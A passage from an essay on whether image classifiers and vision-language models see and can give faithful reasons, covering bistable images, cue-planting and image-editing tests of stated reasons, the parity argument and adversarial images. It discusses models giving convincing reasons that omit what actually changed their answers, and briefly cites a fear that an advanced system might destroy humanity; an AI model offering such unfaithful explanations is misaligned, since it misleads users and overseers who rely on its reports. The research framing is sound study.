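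A better test would use a question that doesn't name either animal but whose answer depends on the reading. In the usual drawing the duck faces left and the rabbit faces right. Researchers could rotate the drawing slightly, so that the model's answers shifted from "duck" towards "rabbit", and then ask in a new conversation which way the animal is facing. If the answers about direction shifted too, the reading would affect more than the choice of a name. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* uses a partial version of this test, asking models how many objects the picture contains to find out whether naming only one animal goes with treating the drawing as one object.

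Such a test would give us some reason to say that the model treats the drawing as a rabbit, but it would not settle whether the drawing looks like a rabbit to the model. The forced-choice results show that changing the wording changes the model's answer, which doesn't settle even whether the model treats the drawing as a rabbit.

### Testing the reasons a model states

Once the program picks "duck", that word becomes part of the input for everything the model writes next. If the user asks why, the model can point to the bill. Had the program picked "rabbit", the model could have pointed to the ears, which are the same two projections. Neither feature explains why the program picked one word over the other, because a random draw decided between them. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments were in a similar position when they explained why they had picked a face they had in fact rejected.

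Most answers are less evenly balanced, and there are two main ways to test whether the reasons stated for them are faithful. One is to alter the feature the model cites, for example by painting the goldfinch's face grey, then ask again and check whether both the answer and the reason change. If the model still answers "goldfinch" with the same confidence but now cites the wing bar, the first answer probably didn't depend on the red face.

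The other way is to plant a cue that a good reason would not mention. Researchers might put a small tag in the corner of every picture of a goldfinch that they show the model as an example, and then put the same tag on a picture of a bunting. There are four possible results:

| Does the tag change the answer? | Does the stated reason mention the tag? | What we can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The reason is faithful in this respect |
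| Yes | No | The reason leaves out something that made a difference |
| No | Yes | The reason probably cites something that made no difference |
| No | No | The test reveals nothing about this reason |

The second row is the most worrying because the model may list real field marks and sound convincing. When researchers plant a cue, they know what changed the answer, so they can reveal that the model left it out of its stated reasons. Altering the cited feature would miss that omission. But researchers can only test for the cues they think of planting.

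### True of the picture but idle in the decision

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the first method in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*. Their models had to judge whether a picture was persuasive for a given message and explain why. For the message "Make coffee at home", one model classified a picture of a kitchen as persuasive and cited the coffee machine in it as the reason, although human raters had not found the picture persuasive. The researchers found that models often treated anything related to the message as evidence that the picture would persuade.

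They tested the stated reasons of four small models in three ways:

- Groundedness: does the picture support what the reason says about it? Another model, GPT-6 Astra, judged this.
- Consistency: does the answer follow from the reason? GPT-5 judged this.
- Sensitivity: does the model become less confident in its answer when the evidence it cited becomes weaker?

For the third test, GPT-5 turned each reason into an instruction for editing the picture, and an image-editing model carried it out. In the coffee example, the edit might remove the machine. The researchers then compared the probability of the original answer before and after the edit:

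change = log P(answer, given the original picture) − log P(answer, given the edited picture)

A reason passed if the change was above zero. It would pass if the probability of "persuasive" fell from 0.80 to 0.30, or only from 0.80 to 0.79, although only the larger drop suggests that the coffee machine mattered much. Lee and colleagues report that tiny changes did not substantially affect their results.

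Before further training, an average of 61.5 per cent of the models' stated reasons were grounded in the picture. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised this to 67.6 per cent, and training on reasons written by larger models raised it to 79.3 per cent. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because when GPT-6 Astra disagreed with human judges, it had usually rejected a reason that they accepted. Training on the larger models' reasons also gave the highest consistency, about nine percentage points higher than before further training.

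Sensitivity, by contrast, was highest in the untrained models, and both kinds of training lowered the average. Lee and colleagues suggest that models trained on detailed reasons learn to mention many things in a picture, including some that matter less to their answers. After this training, the reasons were more accurate about the pictures and fitted the answers better, but they were no better as reports of what had produced the answers.

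We should expect this if the three tests measure different things. A grounded and consistent reason is true of the picture and supports the answer, so it may work as a justifying reason. Only sensitivity bears on whether it was also an explanatory reason. Someone who checked the models' reasons against the pictures would have thought that training had made the reasons more trustworthy, but it had improved only their groundedness and consistency.

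The experiment also suggests that some stated reasons are at least partly faithful. Lee and colleagues compared their edits with random edits and with edits meant to leave the picture equally persuasive, and concluded that the drop in confidence reflected the cited evidence and not just a general reaction to editing. Asking for a reason before the answer also made three of the four untrained models less accurate, by up to 8.3 percentage points. A reason written first is part of the input for the answer, so it can influence the answer and need not be a post-hoc account of it.

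Lee and colleagues warn that their tests cannot prove that a model relied on the reason it stated. People who checked the edits judged that only 74.9 per cent had the intended effect, and an edit may also change other things. Persuasiveness is also unusually open to disagreement, and people are much less likely to disagree about which features count in favour of calling a bird a goldfinch.

For *VB*, Tripathi (2026) photographed scenes twice instead of editing images digitally, changing one thing between the photographs, such as whether an object blocked the view of a room number. Nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether a claim like "the room number is clearly visible" was true, false or impossible to decide from the photograph. Each claim also had a reworded version with the opposite answer. Tripathi could therefore compare how well models that first answered correctly adjusted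 to a changed photograph and to changed wording.

Six of the nine models adjusted better to the wording. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest overall, with 0.728 and 0.727 out of a maximum of 1. These results concern everyday photographs, not bistable pictures, but they show that a model can follow the words of a question better than it follows what the photograph shows.

The models in this test also had to choose a reason from a fixed list, for example that something blocked the view or that the thing was out of frame. Because only one factor changed between the photographs, the test could show whether answers and reasons change together, but its main scores count only answers and confidence. The test also improves on a forced choice by letting the models say that they can't decide. Without that option, a model has to pick an answer even when the picture doesn't support one.

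### Is correct classification evidence of seeing?

Instead of asking a model for reasons, we might look only at whether it gets the answers right. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?*, propose that a machine's classifications can be evidence that it sees. They draw on Wittgenstein's early *Tractatus* (1921), in which he held that the limits of language are the limits of the world. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

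1. A system sees an object in a meaningful sense only if it can describe the object.
2. To classify an object is to describe it with a concept.
3. So if a system classifies an object correctly and stably, this is evidence that it has an adequate description of the object and therefore sees it.

They add that success at telling cats from dogs is weak evidence, because a network might do it by fur texture alone. They compare this to finding out whether a closed box contains water or ice by feeling how cold it is. They wanted a visual task more like finding out whether a coin in the box shows heads or tails, which requires opening the box.

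Their pictures consist of random black and white pixels with the outline of a square in the middle, one pixel wide and all of one colour. In half of the pictures, one pixel of the outline has the wrong colour, so the square is broken. The networks had to tell closed squares from broken ones. In a control task, they had to tell closed squares from pure noise. Three convolutional networks averaged at least 99.96 per cent accuracy on this task, so they could detect the outline.

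On the main task, the networks did very well with small pictures, but as the pictures grew, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The table gives the picture width, in pixels, at and above which even the best of five training runs scored below 70 per cent.

| Training pictures of each kind | ResNet50 (convolutional) | ViT-Base (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 61 | 44 |
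| 10,000 | 92 | 50 |
| 20,000 | 149 | 69 |
| 40,000 | 209 | 68 |

The convolutional networks still classified their training pictures almost perfectly long after their accuracy on new ones had fallen to chance. Peng and colleagues infer that the networks had memorised patterns rather than learned what makes a square complete. The result is useful because a user who saw only the scores on small pictures would have expected the networks to do well on larger ones.

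Their explanation for the failure is less certain. To measure how easily two kinds of picture can be told apart, they compare the steps that turn one into the other with the steps that turn it back. Flipping a pixel breaks the square, and flipping it again repairs it. Since the steps are the same in both directions, they say that the "syntactic distance" is zero and that local cues cannot help. But the same is true of any two black and white pictures of the same size, since flipping the pixels where they differ turns one into the other, and flipping those pixels again turns it back. By this measure, the distance between a square and pure noise is also zero, yet the networks told them apart almost perfectly.

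If we describe the steps as "make this pixel black" and "make this pixel white", the distance between a closed and a broken square is one, as Peng and colleagues' theorem implies. The measure therefore depends on how we describe the steps, and it can't explain why one task was easy and the other hard.

The gap may simply have become too small. For the main tests, the researchers enlarged every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. This makes the wrong pixel about 11 pixels wide and high in a picture that was 20 pixels wide, but only about one pixel wide and high in a picture that was 200 pixels wide. Size can't fully explain the failures, because more training data helped ResNet50 with much finer gaps, and a small transformer that received the pictures unenlarged failed even earlier. But trouble with fine detail is a more ordinary failing than lacking the concept of a complete square.

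The larger problem is the inference from classifying to seeing, which fails in both directions. Someone who glances at a picture 200 pixels wide may easily miss one wrong pixel among the 396 in the square's outline, and so misclassify the square while still seeing it. The three-year-old who lacks the concept of a flat tyre still sees the tyre, so the first premise is false of simple seeing. It is also doubtful of animals.

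A system can also classify perfectly without seeing. The square always has the same position and size for a given picture width, so a short program could read the colours of the 396 pixels in the outline and output "closed" if they were all the same and "broken" otherwise. It would be right every time, at any picture size. By the standard of Peng and colleagues, this accuracy would be excellent evidence that the program sees the square, even though it only compares 396 numbers.

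They could answer that the program does inspect the whole outline, so it has opened the box. "Seeing" would then mean only that the output depends on the right property of the whole figure. Their test is a good way to check this, at least if the pictures rule out other cues, which the photographs of wolves in snow did not. It can therefore help us discover a classifier's explanatory reasons. But even a perfect score gives no evidence about whether anything looks square to the classifier, since the short program would score just as well.

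## Whether machines should be held to a stricter standard than people

A birdwatcher who recognises a goldfinch at a glance usually can't say for certain what made her recognise it, and we believe her anyway. When an image classifier gives the same label, many people want an explanation before they will rely on it. Some philosophers find this inconsistent. Their argument, which we can call the parity argument, runs as follows:

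1. People cannot say what produces their everyday perceptual classifications.
2. We accept those classifications anyway.
3. Machine classifications do not differ from people's in any way that matters.
4. So we should not demand reasons from machines that we do not demand from people.

The conclusion follows only if premise 2 means that we are right to accept people's classifications, because a bad habit would not justify treating machines the same way. Even then, the argument supports only holding people and machines to the same standard, which we could do by demanding more of people.

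### Two defences of parity

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue for holding machines and people to the same standard in decisions such as those about loans and bail. They point out that a loan officer may be swayed by how well an applicant dresses, and that people, including judges, often invent reasons afterwards without realising it. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility, because the trial judge saw how the witness behaved. The judge's view is at least partly a perceptual classification, and it can decide a case.

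Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they object to requiring that explanations reveal a machine's inner workings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of explaining what something does: by its physics, by its design, or by its beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, we accept "she is saving for a house" as an explanation without asking about her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues want comparable explanations of machine decisions, such as which factors counted most or what would have changed the result. An insurer's system might show a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night.

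This works well when the inputs are facts like age and mileage. With images, even an everyday reason, such as that the red face mattered, takes some engineering, because someone usually has to test it on altered pictures.

*Black Boxes, Beetles and Beasts* (Ground, 2025) approaches the question from Wittgenstein's philosophy. Suppose a bank's system refuses someone a credit card, and the bank explains that she didn't meet criteria A, B and C. If programmers wrote the system's rules by hand, this explanation can be true. Some variable in the program stands for a fact about her, and a patient person could in principle follow the same steps to the same refusal. Ground calls such a result "rationally recoverable".

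If the system is a convolutional network, a kind widely used to classify images, the bank's explanation is false. We can describe the network's weights and how training adjusted them, but nobody who asked about the credit card was asking for an explanation in those terms. Ground holds that for some senses of "why" no answer is available, and that followers of Wittgenstein should be "intensely relaxed" about this.

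One reason for such an attitude is Wittgenstein's view that physiology can't clear up what we mean by "seeing" an aspect. A network's weights may be the wrong place to look for reasons, just as neurons are. But Ground's contrast also applies between two ways a person can identify a bird. When a birdwatcher checks a bird against a field guide, anyone can go through the same steps, but the reasons behind her recognition at a glance are no more recoverable than those behind the network's label.

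Even if the philosophical puzzle doesn't trouble us, we also need to know when to rely on a label. *Practice Makes Human* (2025), a chapter in a companion volume, takes a more worried view. It contrasts trained networks with very large decision trees, in which a person can still inspect each step, and calls the function a trained network computes essentially unknowable to us. People nevertheless use such networks for high-stakes decisions. The function as a whole may be essentially unknowable, but researchers can still discover particular explanatory reasons, such as the blue margins that helped one network recognise aeroplanes.

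### Answering a challenge

The obvious objection to premise 1 is that people can cite relevant features when someone challenges their classifications. If a friend doubts that the bird is a goldfinch, the birdwatcher can point to its red face. If he says that other birds have red faces too, she can look for the yellow wing bar.

A defender of parity will reply, citing Nisbett and Wilson, that these may not be the features that led her to say "goldfinch". The reply is fair, but it supports only a weaker premise, that people can't give a complete or certain account of what produced a classification. They sometimes know part of it, as chick sexers do when they say they look at the bead.

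More importantly, the birdwatcher needs only justifying reasons to answer her friend, and she can find them by looking again, even if she doesn't know what first made her say "goldfinch." So people's ignorance of their explanatory reasons does not excuse a machine that can't supply justifying ones, such as a classifier that only outputs labels.

Judges, recruiters and doctors don't have to explain every decision. According to a 2022 report in The Psychologist, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think we are harder on algorithms because we wrongly believe we understand how people decide. If they are right, some of the demand for explanations from machines comes from this mistake. The demand could still be reasonable if machines differ from people in other ways.

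### What we know about the people we trust

Premise 2 leaves out why we accept people's classifications. We believe a birdwatcher partly because she has watched birds for years and has usually been right. When more is at stake, we also ask for reasons, though not for an account of what went on in the person's brain. A radiologist who reports a tumour says where it is and what it looks like, so that a colleague can examine the same spot. A lawyer may ask an eyewitness how far away she was standing and how good the light was, to help the jury decide whether she could have recognised anybody.

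Zerilli and colleagues can accept most of this, because they think the standard should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides. When little is at stake, they would settle for evidence of competence, such as a degree for a person or a certificate for a machine. For medical screening or parole, they also want regular checks on performance. On this view, a radiologist and a program that does the same job should meet the same standard.

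Accountability is harder for machines to match. A radiologist who keeps missing tumours may lose her job, but nobody can punish a classifier. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need the threat of punishment because their motives can lead them astray, and that machines have no such motives. This answers only part of the objection, because accountability also gives someone a reason to look for mistakes and correct them. The people who build or use a classifier have to do that for it, and they can do it properly only if they can find out what went wrong.

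### Machines are things we design

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, use a plane crash to argue that machines differ from people in a way that matters. The crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, killed 189 people. A system that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when the sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the nose down. We most need to know that the design let one faulty sensor bring down a plane. Saying, in Dennett's terms, that the system "believed" the plane was going up and "decided" to correct this leaves that out.

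Their general argument is roughly this:

1. We should make important decisions as transparent as we can at a reasonable cost.
2. We can often explain how a machine's design led to its decision, but we can seldom do the same for a person's brain.
3. So, unless something outweighs this, we should demand more transparency from machines.

They add that we can redesign a machine, which makes us more responsible for what it does than for what other people do. They also say people may have a right to privacy that machines lack. They accept that other considerations can outweigh the stricter standard, for example if applying that standard would prevent a breakthrough.

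The crash is better evidence for the first step than for the second. The aircraft's system was conventional software, so engineers could trace the fault to the sensor, but a trained network's weights are much harder to interpret. A weaker version of the second step is still true, because engineers can run a network on thousands of altered pictures and then retrain it, which nobody can do with a radiologist.

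Günther and Kasirzadeh also doubt that we can always explain a machine's decision by its "beliefs". Dennett holds that we may credit a system with a belief only if doing so helps us predict what it will do. Suppose we said that the network in the well-known snow case believed an animal was a wolf because of its muzzle. We would then expect it to recognise the same wolf on a lawn, and we might well be wrong.

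### Reasons as commitments

When people give a reason for a decision, they often try to act consistently with it afterwards. In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) argues that this can make people more transparent than machines. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone equally inexperienced, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. She therefore has a motive to make her later decisions fit the reason she gave, even if it wasn't why she rejected the first applicant.

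Peters cites follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. People who had explained why they chose a face they had actually rejected tended to choose that face when asked again. In a related experiment, researchers misled people about which political claim they had agreed with. The resulting change in attitude lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for their supposed view.

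A separate program that explains a classifier has no such effect on it. Peters imagines a system that uses ethnicity to predict whether someone will reoffend, and a second program that attributes the predictions to age, which correlates with ethnicity. That explanation will stay false until a programmer notices. Peters also argues that an expert's hunches may come from reasons she considered during her training and has since forgotten, whereas a network can form associations without anyone ever having weighed the reasons for them. He claims only that people are *sometimes* more transparent, since they also break their commitments and absorb prejudices.

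This argument fits hiring better than perception. A birdwatcher who identifies a goldfinch "because of the red face" has hardly committed herself to rejecting young goldfinches, which don't have one yet. If she recognises one anyway, she will change her explanation rather than her classification. Even in hiring, a recruiter's future consistency doesn't help the applicant she has already rejected. The contrast between people and machines is also weaker for a vision-language model, because a reason it writes before its answer can influence that answer, though the influence normally ends with the conversation.

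### Stable, uniform and safe

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that machines may be as transparent as people but argues that their opacity is more dangerous. Human brains evolved slowly and in similar environments, so the processes we can't observe in one another are at least stable and much the same in everyone. Machines change quickly, and their makers train them on different data for different purposes. Hill says that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, but a machine may discriminate in new ways and hide it better. Hill also mentions the fear that an advanced system might destroy humanity while carrying out its instructions. The argument does not favour people as such, since Hill would not trust a new kind of human who varied as much as machines do.

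Zerilli and colleagues could answer that human prejudice is hardly safe, however familiar it is. Uniformity also has a disadvantage, because people who all make the same mistake can't correct one another. Suppose three birdwatchers are each wrong about 10 per cent of birds, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least two of them are wrong about the same bird is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

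If three birdwatchers are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. Three copies of one classifier make identical mistakes, so their vote is still wrong 10 per cent of the time. Real birdwatchers' mistakes are not fully independent, but a second person's opinion is usually more useful than a second copy of the same program. This difference between people and machines also matters, although Hill has a different one in mind.

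### What the labels refer to

We may not even know what a network's label means. Demichelis compares a network in training to a linguist imagined by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A speaker of an unknown language points to a rabbit and says "gavagai". The word might mean the rabbit, its ears or a rabbit in that particular position, and the linguist can't tell which from the pointing alone. Philosophers call this the inscrutability of reference. The same problem arises with the label "wolf" when a network has seen wolves only in snow.

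Demichelis combines this with Wittgenstein's idea of language games, the situations in which people learn and use words. On this view, no set of rules fully captures how we apply a word. Networks also learn from examples rather than rules, so it is a mistake to expect an explanation to uncover the rule behind a label. This partly supports holding machines and people to the same standard, since our own use of language is then a black box too. But Demichelis denies that this makes brains and networks identical, and thinks we must try to interpret systems that discriminate against people.

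The comparison also reveals a difference that counts against premise 3. Quine's linguist can learn more of the language and ask questions. A child who thinks "wolf" means snow will sooner or later say "wolf" when it snows, and someone will correct her. A classifier that only labels pictures does nothing else with the word that could expose the mistake, so someone has to think of showing it a husky in the snow.

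### Adversarial images

Researchers can test premise 3 with adversarial images, pictures designed to make a classifier mislabel them. Some are patterns that look meaningless to us but a network confidently labels as familiar objects. Others are ordinary pictures with small changes, such as a picture of a daisy that a network labels "jaguar". If people and networks classify by much the same features, people should be able to tell what the network is responding to.

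Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, report eight online experiments with 1,800 people. In one, people saw 48 strange patterns that a network had labelled as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. For each pattern, they saw the network's label and another picked at random from the set, and had to guess which one the network had chosen. They picked the right label 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

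A random alternative makes the task fairly easy, because colour alone makes a golden blob look more like a bagel than a pinwheel. In other experiments, people therefore had to choose between the network's top two labels, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", or from all 48 labels. One group was simply asked what each picture showed. The remaining experiments used patterns resembling television static, altered digits, photographs with a small altered patch, and computer-generated objects with misleading textures. In every experiment, most people did better than chance, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines classify images.

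*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement between people and the network. The original paper mostly reported how many people did better than chance, not how often they agreed with the network. The table gives both measures.

| Task | People who did better than chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
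|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static patterns | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered patch | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with misleading textures | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

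Someone guessing at random among 48 labels for each of 48 pictures would match the network's choice once on average. A person who agrees with the network about two pictures and disagrees about the other 46 has therefore done better than chance. The original count included everyone who did better than chance, plus half of the people who agreed about exactly one picture. By this method, about 45 per cent of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. Their probability of matching no labels is (47/48)⁴⁸, or about 36 per cent, and their probability of exactly one match is about 37 per cent. That leaves about 26 per cent with two or more matches, and adding half of the 37 per cent gives the total.

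Dujmović and colleagues also ran a new experiment with ten of the patterns, in which people chose between the network's label and alternatives that shared some visible feature with the pattern. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, for example, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People chose the network's label 28.5 per cent of the time, where chance would give 25 per cent. When the alternatives were random, they chose it 49.8 per cent of the time. The network had been more than 99 per cent confident in its labels when choosing from all 1,000. In another experiment, people did no better than chance on static patterns that the researchers had generated themselves.

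Zhou and Firestone had already accepted that people probably could not decipher some adversarial images. In a well-known example, tiny changes throughout a photograph of a panda make a network label it "gibbon". They argued that such cases may reflect the limits of our eyes rather than a difference in how we classify objects. Dujmović and colleagues answer that some networks also go wrong after changes that people can easily see but ignore, such as changes to a picture's colours or an object's pose.

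Different networks can also make the same mistake. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 patterns that fooled at least nine of ten networks. Two networks picked at random gave these patterns the same label more than 90 per cent of the time, but people choosing among similar-looking labels picked the networks' label less often than chance would predict. So a second network does not necessarily provide an independent check on the first.

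Both papers are about convolutional networks from the 2010s, so they are weak evidence about newer systems. But they show that premise 3 is false of some classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs. People can sometimes guess what such a network is responding to, but often not well enough to predict its mistakes.

### Looking like a bagel

Zhou and Firestone offer another explanation of why the networks' labels seem so strange. People distinguish between what a thing looks *like* and what it looks to *be*. A cloud can look like a dog, and a snakeskin shoe like a snake, without appearing to be one. An ordinary classifier can't make this distinction, because it has to choose the best match from its list. The golden blob does look more like a bagel than a baseball, so "bagel" may be a sensible choice from that list.

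This makes some of the mistakes less mysterious, but it also counts against premise 3. When a birdwatcher says "goldfinch", she normally means that the bird is one, and if she sees only a likeness, she can say so. A user who sees the label "bagel" can't tell whether the network has found a bagel or only something that resembles one. Ignoring labels with low scores would not solve the problem, since the networks often gave meaningless patterns extremely high scores. A vision-language model can at least write "this looks like a bagel", although we would have to test whether it correctly distinguishes looking like a bagel from being one.

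### Labels that decide something about a person

The differences between people and machines don't always justify asking machines for reasons. Someone who uses a phone app to identify a bird in the garden loses little if the label is wrong, and can check it against a field guide. Evidence that the app usually gets garden birds right is enough. In this case the conclusion of the parity argument seems correct, even if premise 3 is false.

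More is at stake when a label is used to make a decision about a person. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that under European data protection law, people should have access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords went further, saying that no system with a substantial effect on someone's life should be used unless it can fully explain its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues object that people can't meet this standard either, and that insisting on it could mean using less accurate machines. If an opaque classifier misreads 30 scans in 1,000 and a more transparent one misreads 50, choosing the transparent one means 20 more mistakes per 1,000 scans. But Rudin, in her work on interpretable models, disputes that transparency reduces accuracy.

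Zerilli and colleagues also mention that face-recognition systems trained mostly on white people's faces might reject an Asian applicant's passport photograph because her eyes appear closed. If her eyes are open, she needs to know why the system rejected her photograph so that she can show the mistake, even if the system is right about 99 per cent of photographs. A clerk who rejected the photograph would owe her the same explanation. But the system may make the same mistake about many other applicants, in every office that uses it. Its makers can test it on thousands of faces and retrain it, so it is reasonable to require them to do so before the system is used to check passport photographs.
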